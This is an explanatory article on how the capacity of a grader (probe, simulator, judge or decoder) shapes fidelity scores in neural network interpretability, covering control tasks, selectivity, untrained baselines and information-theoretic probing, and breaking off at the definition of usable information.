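# How the Grader's Capacity Affects Fidelity Scores for Interpretations of Neural Networks

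## What is a grader of interpretations, and what is its capacity?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers in this field produce interpretations, which are statements about what some part of a network represents or does. They usually score an interpretation by how well it fits the network, and a second model usually computes the score. The score therefore depends on both models. A powerful second model can produce a high score for an interpretation that contains little information, while a weak one can produce a low score even when the interpretation is correct.

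A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes one list for each token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model still widely used in research, an activation holds 768 numbers. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and contributes one of these numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a single direction, that is associated with a concept and influences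 the model's behavior where the concept matters.

Two typical interpretations are "this layer encodes part of speech" and "this feature fires on legal text", and both are ambiguous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of claims like the second. Such a claim may mean that the neuron activates on all texts about the concept and on no others, or that the neuron carries the concept causally, so that changing its value changes what the model does with the concept. "Encodes" could similarly mean that someone can recover the part of speech from the activation, or that later layers use it.

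Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a method for turning activations into text, gives this as the reason for using another model. Researchers can instead check what should follow if an interpretation is correct. If a layer encodes part of speech, a classifier that receives only the layer's activations should be able to name the part of speech. If a feature fires on legal text, someone who has read that description should be able to predict which passages activate it.

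People can make such predictions themselves, and at first they did, one neuron at a time, but there are too many neurons to keep doing this by hand. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, came with explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, which GPT-4 both wrote and scored. Most scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, which OpenAI said meant that "according to GPT-4" they account for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. The qualification is important because a different scorer could have produced a different list.

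### The kinds of grader

A grader is whatever turns an interpretation into a score, and a fidelity score is a number meant to measure how well the interpretation matches the network. The literature mostly uses five kinds of grader.

- A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property from activations, and its accuracy is the score.
- An alignment map matches parts of the activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm; researchers then swap those parts between inputs and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
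- A decoder rebuilds the activation from the interpretation, which may be a short list of active features or a paragraph of text, and scores by how close it gets.
- A simulator is a language model that reads an explanation and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token.
- A judge is a language model that reads an explanation next to some examples and gives a verdict, for instance on whether the feature is active in a passage.

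The choice of grader determines which mistakes lower an interpretation's score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only when the word follows "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just "the word *stop*", which is too broad, a simulator will predict activity on every "stop", but its predictions can still correlate strongly with the feature's real activity. Asking a judge to separate passages where the feature fires on "stop" from passages where it doesn't would expose the error.

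*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out what a probe's score depends on. Let *f* be the network and *f_l(x)* its activation at layer *l* for input *x*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a guess at the property *z*. The measured performance is PERF(*g*, *f*, *D_O*, *D_P*), where *D_O* is the dataset used to train the network and *D_P* is the dataset used to train and test the probe. The interpretation is about *f*, but the score also depends on *g*, *D_O* and *D_P*. Belinkov asks whether a performance of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be determined from the figure alone.

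Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a score between two reference points: a floor, which is the score that simple inputs can reach without the network, and a ceiling, which is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. After a shift in the data, the variance explained by a probe for the total precision of those studies fell from 64% to 40%, but the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%. As a share of the distance from floor to ceiling, the probe's score was 78% before the shift and 82% after. The data had become less informative, but the network was extracting about the same share of what remained, so the drop in the raw score did not show that its representation had broken down.

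### Five parts of capacity

A grader's capacity is what it can achieve by itself. The word often refers only to a model's size, but that definition is too narrow for graders that have already learned English.

The first part of a grader's capacity is its function class and size. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's entries per class and picks the class with the highest sum. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can combine entries in ways that no weighted sum can. Barez and colleagues note that when only a complex probe recovers a property, the network may hold the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other things in the activation. The same doubt applies to alignment maps, which can also be linear or arbitrarily complex.

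The amount of training data works in two directions. With few examples, a probe can learn its training set by rote. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet only 165 of them did reasonably well on new data, and the other 426 had memorised. Testing on fresh examples catches that. With many examples the problem is harder to spot, because the probe can learn the task. Given enough labelled sentences, a part-of-speech probe can learn that "the" is a determiner, provided the activation identifies the word. It will go on to label "the" correctly in sentences it has never met, whether or not the network ever sorted words into grammatical categories. (Control tasks, which give each word a random label, are a way to measure this.)

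A grader's prior knowledge is the knowledge it has from earlier training. Simulators and judges have a great deal of it and could not work without it. When an explanation is just "legal text", the language model has to supply the fact that "hereinafter" belongs in legal text and "omelette" doesn't. A simulator with more knowledge of contracts can therefore get a better score for the same explanation of the same feature.

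A grader also needs test material besides the interpretation, and that material can reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the stored test snippets on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site cuts most of its active examples as windows around the token where the feature fires most strongly, so the peak is usually in the middle. Chen trained a small scorer on these snippets without explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them.

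The last part of a grader's capacity is joint training with the thing it grades. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation and writes text about it, and a reconstructor, the grader, which tries to rebuild the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two together to minimise the expected squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. They note that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The pair could in principle settle on a private code, in which "rabbit" stands for a large value in some coordinate that has nothing to do with rabbits, and still score well. To keep the text readable, they start both models from ordinary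 summaries and add a penalty on the verbalizer. A grader that had never trained with the verbalizer could not share such a code.

These parts can vary separately. A linear probe has a weak function class but may be trained on a great deal of data. A judge may have no training on the task and still be able to use everything it learned in pretraining.

### A worked example with two bits

Suppose a network stores two bits, *a* and *b*, in two coordinates of an activation and does nothing else with them. The possible activations are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the corners of a square. A researcher wants to know whether the activation encodes *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

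A linear grader outputs 1 whenever *w₁a* + *w₂b* exceeds some threshold *t*. It is right on (0,0) only if *t* is at least 0, and right on (1,0) and (0,1) only if *w₁* and *w₂* are both greater than *t*. But then *w₁* + *w₂* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the grader also outputs 1 on (1,1), where the right answer is 0. It can therefore get at most three of the four inputs right, an accuracy of 75%, which it reaches by outputting 1 unless both bits are 0.

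A grader with one hidden layer can reach 100% accuracy on XOR. One hidden unit computes *a* + *b* and another computes *a* + *b* − 1, with negative results set to zero. The output is the first minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), exactly matching XOR.

The network and its activations are the same in both cases. The scores differ by 25 points only because the stronger grader performs a step that the network never performed.

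The linear grader also scores well on random labels, so a high score alone is not reliable evidence of fidelity for this grader either. There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to four points, and a straight line can separate the classes in 14 of them. On the other two, XOR and its reverse, the linear grader still gets 75%. Averaged over all 16 labelings, its best accuracy is (14 × 100% + 2 × 75%) / 16, or about 97%.

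| Labels on the four points | Best linear grader | Grader with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| The bit *a* | 100% | 100% |
| *a* XOR *b* | 75% | 100% |
| Random labels, mean over all 16 | 97% | 100% |

A linear grader's 100% score on the bit *a* reflects real structure, since *a* is in the first coordinate. But the grader would average only three percentage points lower on meaningless labels. With so few data points, even a perfect score from the weakest grader in the table is poor evidence.

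Four points is an artificially small number, but a linear classifier can fit more points as the activation's dimension grows. In *d* dimensions, it can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points, barring coincidences such as three points on one line. For an activation with 768 entries, that is 769 examples. If the labels are random, a perfect fit remains likely up to roughly twice as many examples as dimensions, here about 1,500. A linear probe trained on a few hundred examples is therefore not a weak grader in any useful sense, and its accuracy on those examples is almost uninformative. Accuracy on new examples is more informative, but the square has no new examples because its four corners are the only possible activations.

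### Two ways to misread a score

The hidden-layer grader scores 100% because it computes XOR itself; the network does not. Concluding from the score that the network computes XOR is an error we can call false credit, because it credits the network with the grader's work. False credit also occurs outside toy examples. *Shared Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of image encoders, found that a probe recovered the shape of components in an image better from an untrained encoder than from any of the trained ones, so learning cannot explain the probe's success. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies that had used probes to argue that language models track where places are, the state of an Othello game, whether a statement is true, and what sort of person is typing. For each property, Garg estimated how well one could predict it from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but in other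 cases the text explained most of the probe's success.

The linear grader scores only 75% even though the two coordinates fully determine the value of XOR. Concluding from this score that the activation lacks the information would be the opposite mistake. This is missed structure, where the score is low because the grader could not extract information that the network contains. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the improper uses of probing. Missed structure is hard to rule out by experiment, because every search uses a particular grader and a failure may reflect that grader's limits. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a two-layer MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units recovered structure in five cases and found none in five others, where a larger probe might still find some.

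The right score for the square depends on the claim. It is 75% if the claim is that the network has computed XOR and made the answer available to a weighted sum, and 100% if the claim is only that the activation determines XOR. The theory of usable information makes this dependence explicit by specifying the family of predictors that may extract the information. Most published interpretations don't specify which claim they make, and adjusting the grader can't make up for that. A weaker grader is less likely to give false credit but more likely to miss structure, and the reverse is true of a stronger one.

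## How much of a probe's accuracy is the probe's own work?

Probing began around 2015, when researchers trained small classifiers on word vectors to find out which grammatical properties the vectors held. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a linear probe to every layer of a trained network, without altering the network, and measured how accurately each probe classified images. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error on new images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

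That fall occurs because a weighted sum can use the information about the class more easily at deeper layers, not because those layers hold more of it. Each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so no layer can hold more information about the class than the pixels do. The network's own last layer is a linear classifier, so a linear probe measures how close the activations are to a form that layer can use.

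Unlike thermometers, probes learn, so some of their accuracy may be their own work. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, hold a few million numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio gave their probes a random subset of them, partly to keep the probes from fitting meaningless labels. In language research, MLP probes became at least as common as linear ones. Both kinds reached high accuracies, but it was unclear how much of that accuracy came from the probes' own learning.

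### Untrained networks as a baseline

One way to gauge how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy is to probe an untrained network. Alain and Bengio did this in passing with a small network for handwritten digits. The probe's error was 8% at the input and 2% after the network's random layers. Random transformations can make data easier to classify, so a probe may do well even on activations from an untrained network.

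Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison systematically for language. They used LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They trained some on language modeling, translation and other tasks, and left others with random weights. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to identify each word's part of speech in newspaper text, using all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences. The table gives first-layer accuracies for an untrained network and for a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most common tag, without a network.

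| Labelled data for the probe | Untrained network | Trained language model | Most common tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

The accuracy gap between probes on trained and untrained networks depends heavily on how much data the probes get. Training the network adds twenty points with 1% of the data, but seems to add three with all of it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with many examples memorises words and their neighbours along with their tags. To check, they trained probes to name nearby words from an activation, and probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. An untrained LSTM scrambles the words but keeps them distinguishable, so a probe with enough examples can learn which pattern stands for which word. With a few hundred sentences it can't, and it does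 worse than the lookup table.

Networks with random weights are still used as a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It shows that a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from a BERT language model with random weights. The paper proposes a significance test that compares the real network's score with the scores of many randomised versions. For probing, this test removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

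A second trained model can also serve as the baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which kind of response the model would give, with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers. An identical probe on a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses reached 0.72. The responses were therefore largely predictable from the prompts. Only the remaining margin of about 14 points could reflect something specific to the larger model, and some of that may come from the larger model encoding the prompts in more detail.

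### How a control task works

An untrained baseline changes the network and keeps the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead keeps the network and gives the probe a task with no linguistic content. For part of speech, with 45 possible tags, it constructs this task as follows.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus. Linguists call each of these a word type, and each occurrence of it a token.
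2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, independently of all other words. Common tags come up more often, as they do in the real data.
3. Relabel the corpus, so that every occurrence of a word carries its random tag whatever the context.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and test it on new sentences.

In the real task, "dogs" is a noun in "he chases the dogs" and a verb in "the sailor dogs the hatch". In the control task, it might be tagged as a preposition in both. Its control tag is unrelated to the tag for "cats", so grammar doesn't help. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise its label.

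On a control task, a probe can only guess the label of a word that did not appear in training. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type appeared in the training set, plus correct guesses on the rest. If 95% of the test tokens are words from the training set and one guess in ten is correct, the maximum is 95.5%.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang want a probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

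The probes were trained on activations from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model, using about 40,000 sentences. The standard MLP probes had 1,000 hidden units per layer, while the narrow versions reduced the activation to ten dimensions.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
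| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, narrow | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, narrow | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the MLP raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and almost 22 points on random ones, so the extra capacity is nearly all capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so its accuracy is hardly a neutral measure of the representation either.

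The MLP's 4.5 is the difference between the scores of two separately trained probes, so it doesn't measure how much of the 97.3 came from the network. The probe trained on real tags may have memorised very little. But because a probe of this design can reach 92.8 by memorising, 97.3 alone would be weak evidence about ELMo.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it made the MLP slightly less selective. Dropout guards against failure on new examples, and memorising words doesn't cause that failure because the same words appear in new sentences. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also helped with part of speech, as did a penalty on large weights, though only at some settings.

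The second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but that figure belongs to the run with dropout.) The MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was slightly negative. But here it led the bilinear probe by more than three points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo has some information about syntax that a bilinear probe cannot extract, which someone who picked the most selective probe would have missed.

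### A ranking that reverses

Several earlier studies found that part of speech is easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The control accuracies here are calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
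|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use the identity of a word as a clue to its tag, and that this identity is easier to extract from layer 1 because it is closer to the input. A probe on layer 2 is almost as accurate even though word identity is harder to extract there, so it must be relying on something else, possibly a real representation of part of speech.

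The untrained LSTM is a stronger example. Its probe is only 0.3 points less accurate than the probe on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity is 10.8 points lower. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about part of speech.

The reversal is less general than Hewitt and Liang's text implies. They describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe on both tasks, but in their own figures for the bilinear probe on grammatical dependencies, layer 1 is more accurate (89.7 vs. 84.5) and slightly more selective (6.7 vs. 6.2).

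### What the control misses

This kind of control task detects whether a probe memorises a label for each word type, but probes can do other work too. Looking at individual errors, Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while linear probes tended to tag it correctly as singular. They suspect that the MLP itself combined separate signals for proper nouns and plural endings. The hidden-layer grader did something similar when it computed XOR from two bits, and random word labels would not measure this kind of work. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build such a control for a property of a whole sentence, where there may be no repeated item to memorise.

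Selectivity can also be low without any fault in the probe. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, ran faithful word-type controls on two Pythia models at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative at every point for two properties, the length of a word's grammatical link and its depth in the sentence's tree. Both depend mostly on context, and a linear probe can more easily identify a word and output its random label than predict either property. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily during training, so the models were evidently learning something about them.

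In the same experiments, some probes predicted statistics of word sequences. For these, Wang and colleagues let no sequence appear in both the training and the test data, so memorisation was useless. The control scores were below zero, on a scale where zero means predicting the average, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score. When a probe can't possibly pass the control, the control adds no information beyond the probe's accuracy.

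*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) raised a more basic objection. Hewitt and Liang had written that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". If so, the same probe should do equally well on the control task whatever activations it receives. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a copy with randomly reset weights. Besides the usual probes, they tried prompting, which learns a series of vectors to put in front of the input so that GPT-2 produces the tag without a separate classifier.

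| Method | Real, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Real, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. The probe needs the word's identity, which has to come from the network.

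Prompting also ranks differently under the two baselines. Its selectivity on the trained model is 19.8, the lowest of the three methods, so by that measure it would be the worst. But on the random model it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which would make it the method that learns least by itself.

Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relied on this, since it kept the probe the same and changed only the activations. Selectivity is safest for choosing between probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between layers or networks may mean that one represents the property better, or only that word identity is harder to decode from it.

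Unlike Li and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang found a higher control accuracy in an untrained model, an LSTM, than in a trained one, ELMo. Their LSTM still received trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. Li and colleagues also trained each probe for a single pass through the data, which may be too short to learn thousands of arbitrary patterns. In the Pythia models, the control scores hardly changed between the first training step, when the weights are still almost random, and the last, so subtracting them mostly lowered the accuracy curves by a constant. Wang and colleagues tested whether a concept's alignment with the training loss peaked before the probe improved fastest, and using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the answer in 2 of 24 cases.

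Pimentel and colleagues object to limiting a probe's capacity, arguing that a probe cannot add information. Voita and Titov would rather have the score include how much effort it takes to extract the information.

### How later studies use these controls

A demanding control can still overturn a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* counts a probe as successful only if it clearly beats its control. On a task about the colours of objects, MLP probes put the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. But the control probes did as well or better in every model (in one Llama model, the control reached 88% and the real probe 82%), so the study recorded six null results. On a task about word categories, the real probes in two Gemma models clearly beat their controls, scoring at least 93% against at most 20%.

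*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) closely follows Hewitt and Liang's 2019 method, giving each distinct word one random part of speech. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. Their MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, a selectivity of 33, which is far above the 4.5 of the MLP on ELMo. But they stopped the control probe after as many updates as the real task had needed. Random labels may well take longer to learn, so the stopping rule could explain some of the difference.

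Other papers cite Hewitt and Liang but omit their rule that a repeated word always gets the same random label. The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends control-task baselines for all probing research, but it defines them as random labels on "inputs" and doesn't mention repeated words. If every example gets its own random label, nothing learned in training carries over to the test set. Even a probe with perfect memory will then score at chance, so selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant.

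*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that its own control stays at chance "by construction". On one group of tasks, selectivity and raw accuracy rose almost equally through the first layer, by 26.70 and 26.71 points. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter to each question in a visual benchmark and concludes from the resulting selectivity that its finding is not an artifact of the probe. If the questions in the test folds are new to the probe, as they normally are in cross-validation, this control could not have revealed such an artifact.

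*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) correctly notes that shuffled labels show whether a probe's performance on new data depends on the match between labels and activations, or whether label balance and the fitting procedure could produce it. The study also uses a separate classifier that is given only the surface text.

The more inventive adaptations target the specific shortcut a probe could take in each setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead another run to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control assigns a random label to each position rather than to each word. Another shuffles the real labels among activations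 at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this second control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), work on directions for behaviours such as refusal often lacks such controls. Researchers find these directions by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, then apply them to different data, so memorising labels is less of a danger. The study randomises the labels in one control and the direction in another. The two controls' scores differ more in spread than in average, so the study compares each result with the spread of its own control.

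## If a probe cannot add information, why limit it?

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that memorise badly, which are usually small. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead recommend the most accurate probe you can train, however large. On a new sentence, a probe receives only the activation, so if the activation helps it name a word's part of speech, the activation must contain information about the part of speech. A larger probe can only find more of the information already there.

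### Why a stronger probe gives a better estimate

The argument relies on Claude Shannon's measure of information. Let *Y* be the property, such as part of speech, and *X* the activation. The entropy *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before anyone looks at the activation. Sixteen equally common tags have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used, some of the 16 tags are more common than others, and the entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the activation and can make perfect use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

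*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

Nobody can compute *H*(*Y*|*X*) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each tag given each activation. A probe supplies guesses at those probabilities. Its log loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct tag, so a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of one half loses 1 bit. On average,

log loss = *H*(*Y*|*X*) + KL

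where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative. So *H*(*Y*) minus the probe's loss is always an underestimate of the mutual information (apart from sampling error), and a better probe comes closer to the true value without overshooting it. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activation encodes linguistic structure or "has the probe just learned the task?" Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, since learning the task well is exactly what makes the estimate accurate.

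### The activation holds what the sentence holds

Applying any function *c* to data *X* can lose information about *Y* but never add any. This theorem is called the data-processing inequality and is written *I*(*c*(*X*);*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Pimentel and colleagues apply the inequality in both directions. The network computes its activations *X* from the sentence *S*, so they can't hold more information about *Y* than the sentence does, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*Y*). If no two sentences produce the same activations, then some function, possibly a very complicated one, turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives *I*(*S*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*), so the two quantities are equal.

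In 2020 the supposition rested on the argument that, because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT models. With random initial weights and any finite number of training steps, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activation at the last token is zero. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activation in any model or layer they tested.

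Nikolaou and colleagues went on to recover 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 small. Their algorithm works through the prompt one token at a time, running candidate tokens through the network until one reproduces the stored activation. This is a very strong grader, since it contains the whole language model. It can also rely on tiny differences. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of the two closest prompts were only 0.001 apart. The researchers conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. That is right for mutual information, but an ordinary probe may still be unable to recover the information.

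The theorem also covers untrained networks, so by this measure the activations of a network with random weights contain as much information about part of speech as those of a trained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence. They write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in activations is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance.

### Control functions and information gain

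Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's score needs a baseline, but they object to random labels. Giving "love" one label everywhere removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. Selectivity also penalises probes for memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. As for the MLP's mistakes on words like "Systems", Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is still less likely to mislead overall. (For part of speech, the MLP's advantage was a tenth of a point, so this reply doesn't carry much weight there.)

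Their alternative leaves the labels alone and degrades the activation. A control function *c* removes part of what the activation holds. Theirs keeps only the identity of the word and replaces it with a fixed vector, the same in every sentence. They tried two kinds of vector: fastText vectors, which come from earlier training on a large body of text, and "one-hot" vectors, which start out arbitrary and which the probe has to learn for itself. The information gain is

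*G* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) − *I*(*c*(*X*);*Y*)

or the information that the activation holds beyond the identity of the word. To estimate it, they trained one MLP on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, and subtracted the first loss from the second. They searched over 50 probes for each estimate.

They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The table gives part-of-speech results for five of them, in bits.

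| Language | Entropy of tags | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Loss with one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by at most 8.8% of the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues also probed for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, and there BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by between 1.2% (Turkish) and 12.2% (English). They infer that most words are not very ambiguous in part of speech, which makes part of speech a poor test of what a network encodes about context.

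Some of these figures are impossible if they measure mutual information. The gain can't be negative, because the fixed vector is a function of the activation. The two kinds of fixed vector should also leave the same uncertainty, since both identify the word and nothing else. Yet in Tamil, fastText vectors leave 0.47 bits and one-hot vectors leave 1.57. The Tamil probes had only about 6,300 words to learn from. FastText vectors place similar words close together, whereas a probe with one-hot vectors has to learn about every word separately. The estimates evidently depend on what the probe can learn from the data. Pimentel and colleagues explain the negative gains the same way, and they call for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

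A perfect probe would measure how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's tag. That is a fact about the language, so the result would be the same for every network that preserves the sentence, and the probe could not distinguish between those networks.

### A defence of the distinction

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang. They rewrite the loss as

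log loss = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*;*Y*) + KL

The entropy of the tags is fixed, so the loss can be low either because the activation holds a lot of information about the tags or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL divergence small. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

In Pimentel and colleagues' equation, KL is the error of the estimate. But their theorem implies that if every layer preserves the sentence, *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the same for every layer, so any difference in loss between layers comes entirely from KL. The same holds for the difference between a trained and an untrained network. Discarding KL as error therefore means discarding everything that probing studies had found interesting.

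Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If selectivity uses log loss instead of accuracy, both methods subtract one loss from another, and the error of each is a difference between two KL terms, plus a constant. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the activation identifies. The term this affects is constant for a given set of activations, so the conclusion still holds if researchers only compare probes on the same activations.

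Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment is less convincing. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by selectivity and by information gain. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. They describe this as high agreement because selectivity in accuracy correlates no better with selectivity in log loss (0.13, 0.06 and 0.06). But those last figures compare selectivity with itself under two scores, so they better support the conclusion that accuracy and log loss rank probes very differently than the conclusion that selectivity and information gain agree.

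### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already provided a possible definition of ease of extraction. It starts from the fact that Shannon's measure of information assumes unlimited computing power. An army that intercepts encrypted messages has a great deal of information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because it could decrypt the messages with enough computation, but in practice it has none it can use.

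Their definition therefore begins with a family *V* of predictors, for instance all logistic regressions. Each predictor takes a value of *X*, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for each value of *Y*. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest expected log loss that any member can achieve:

*H_V*(*Y*|*X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)]

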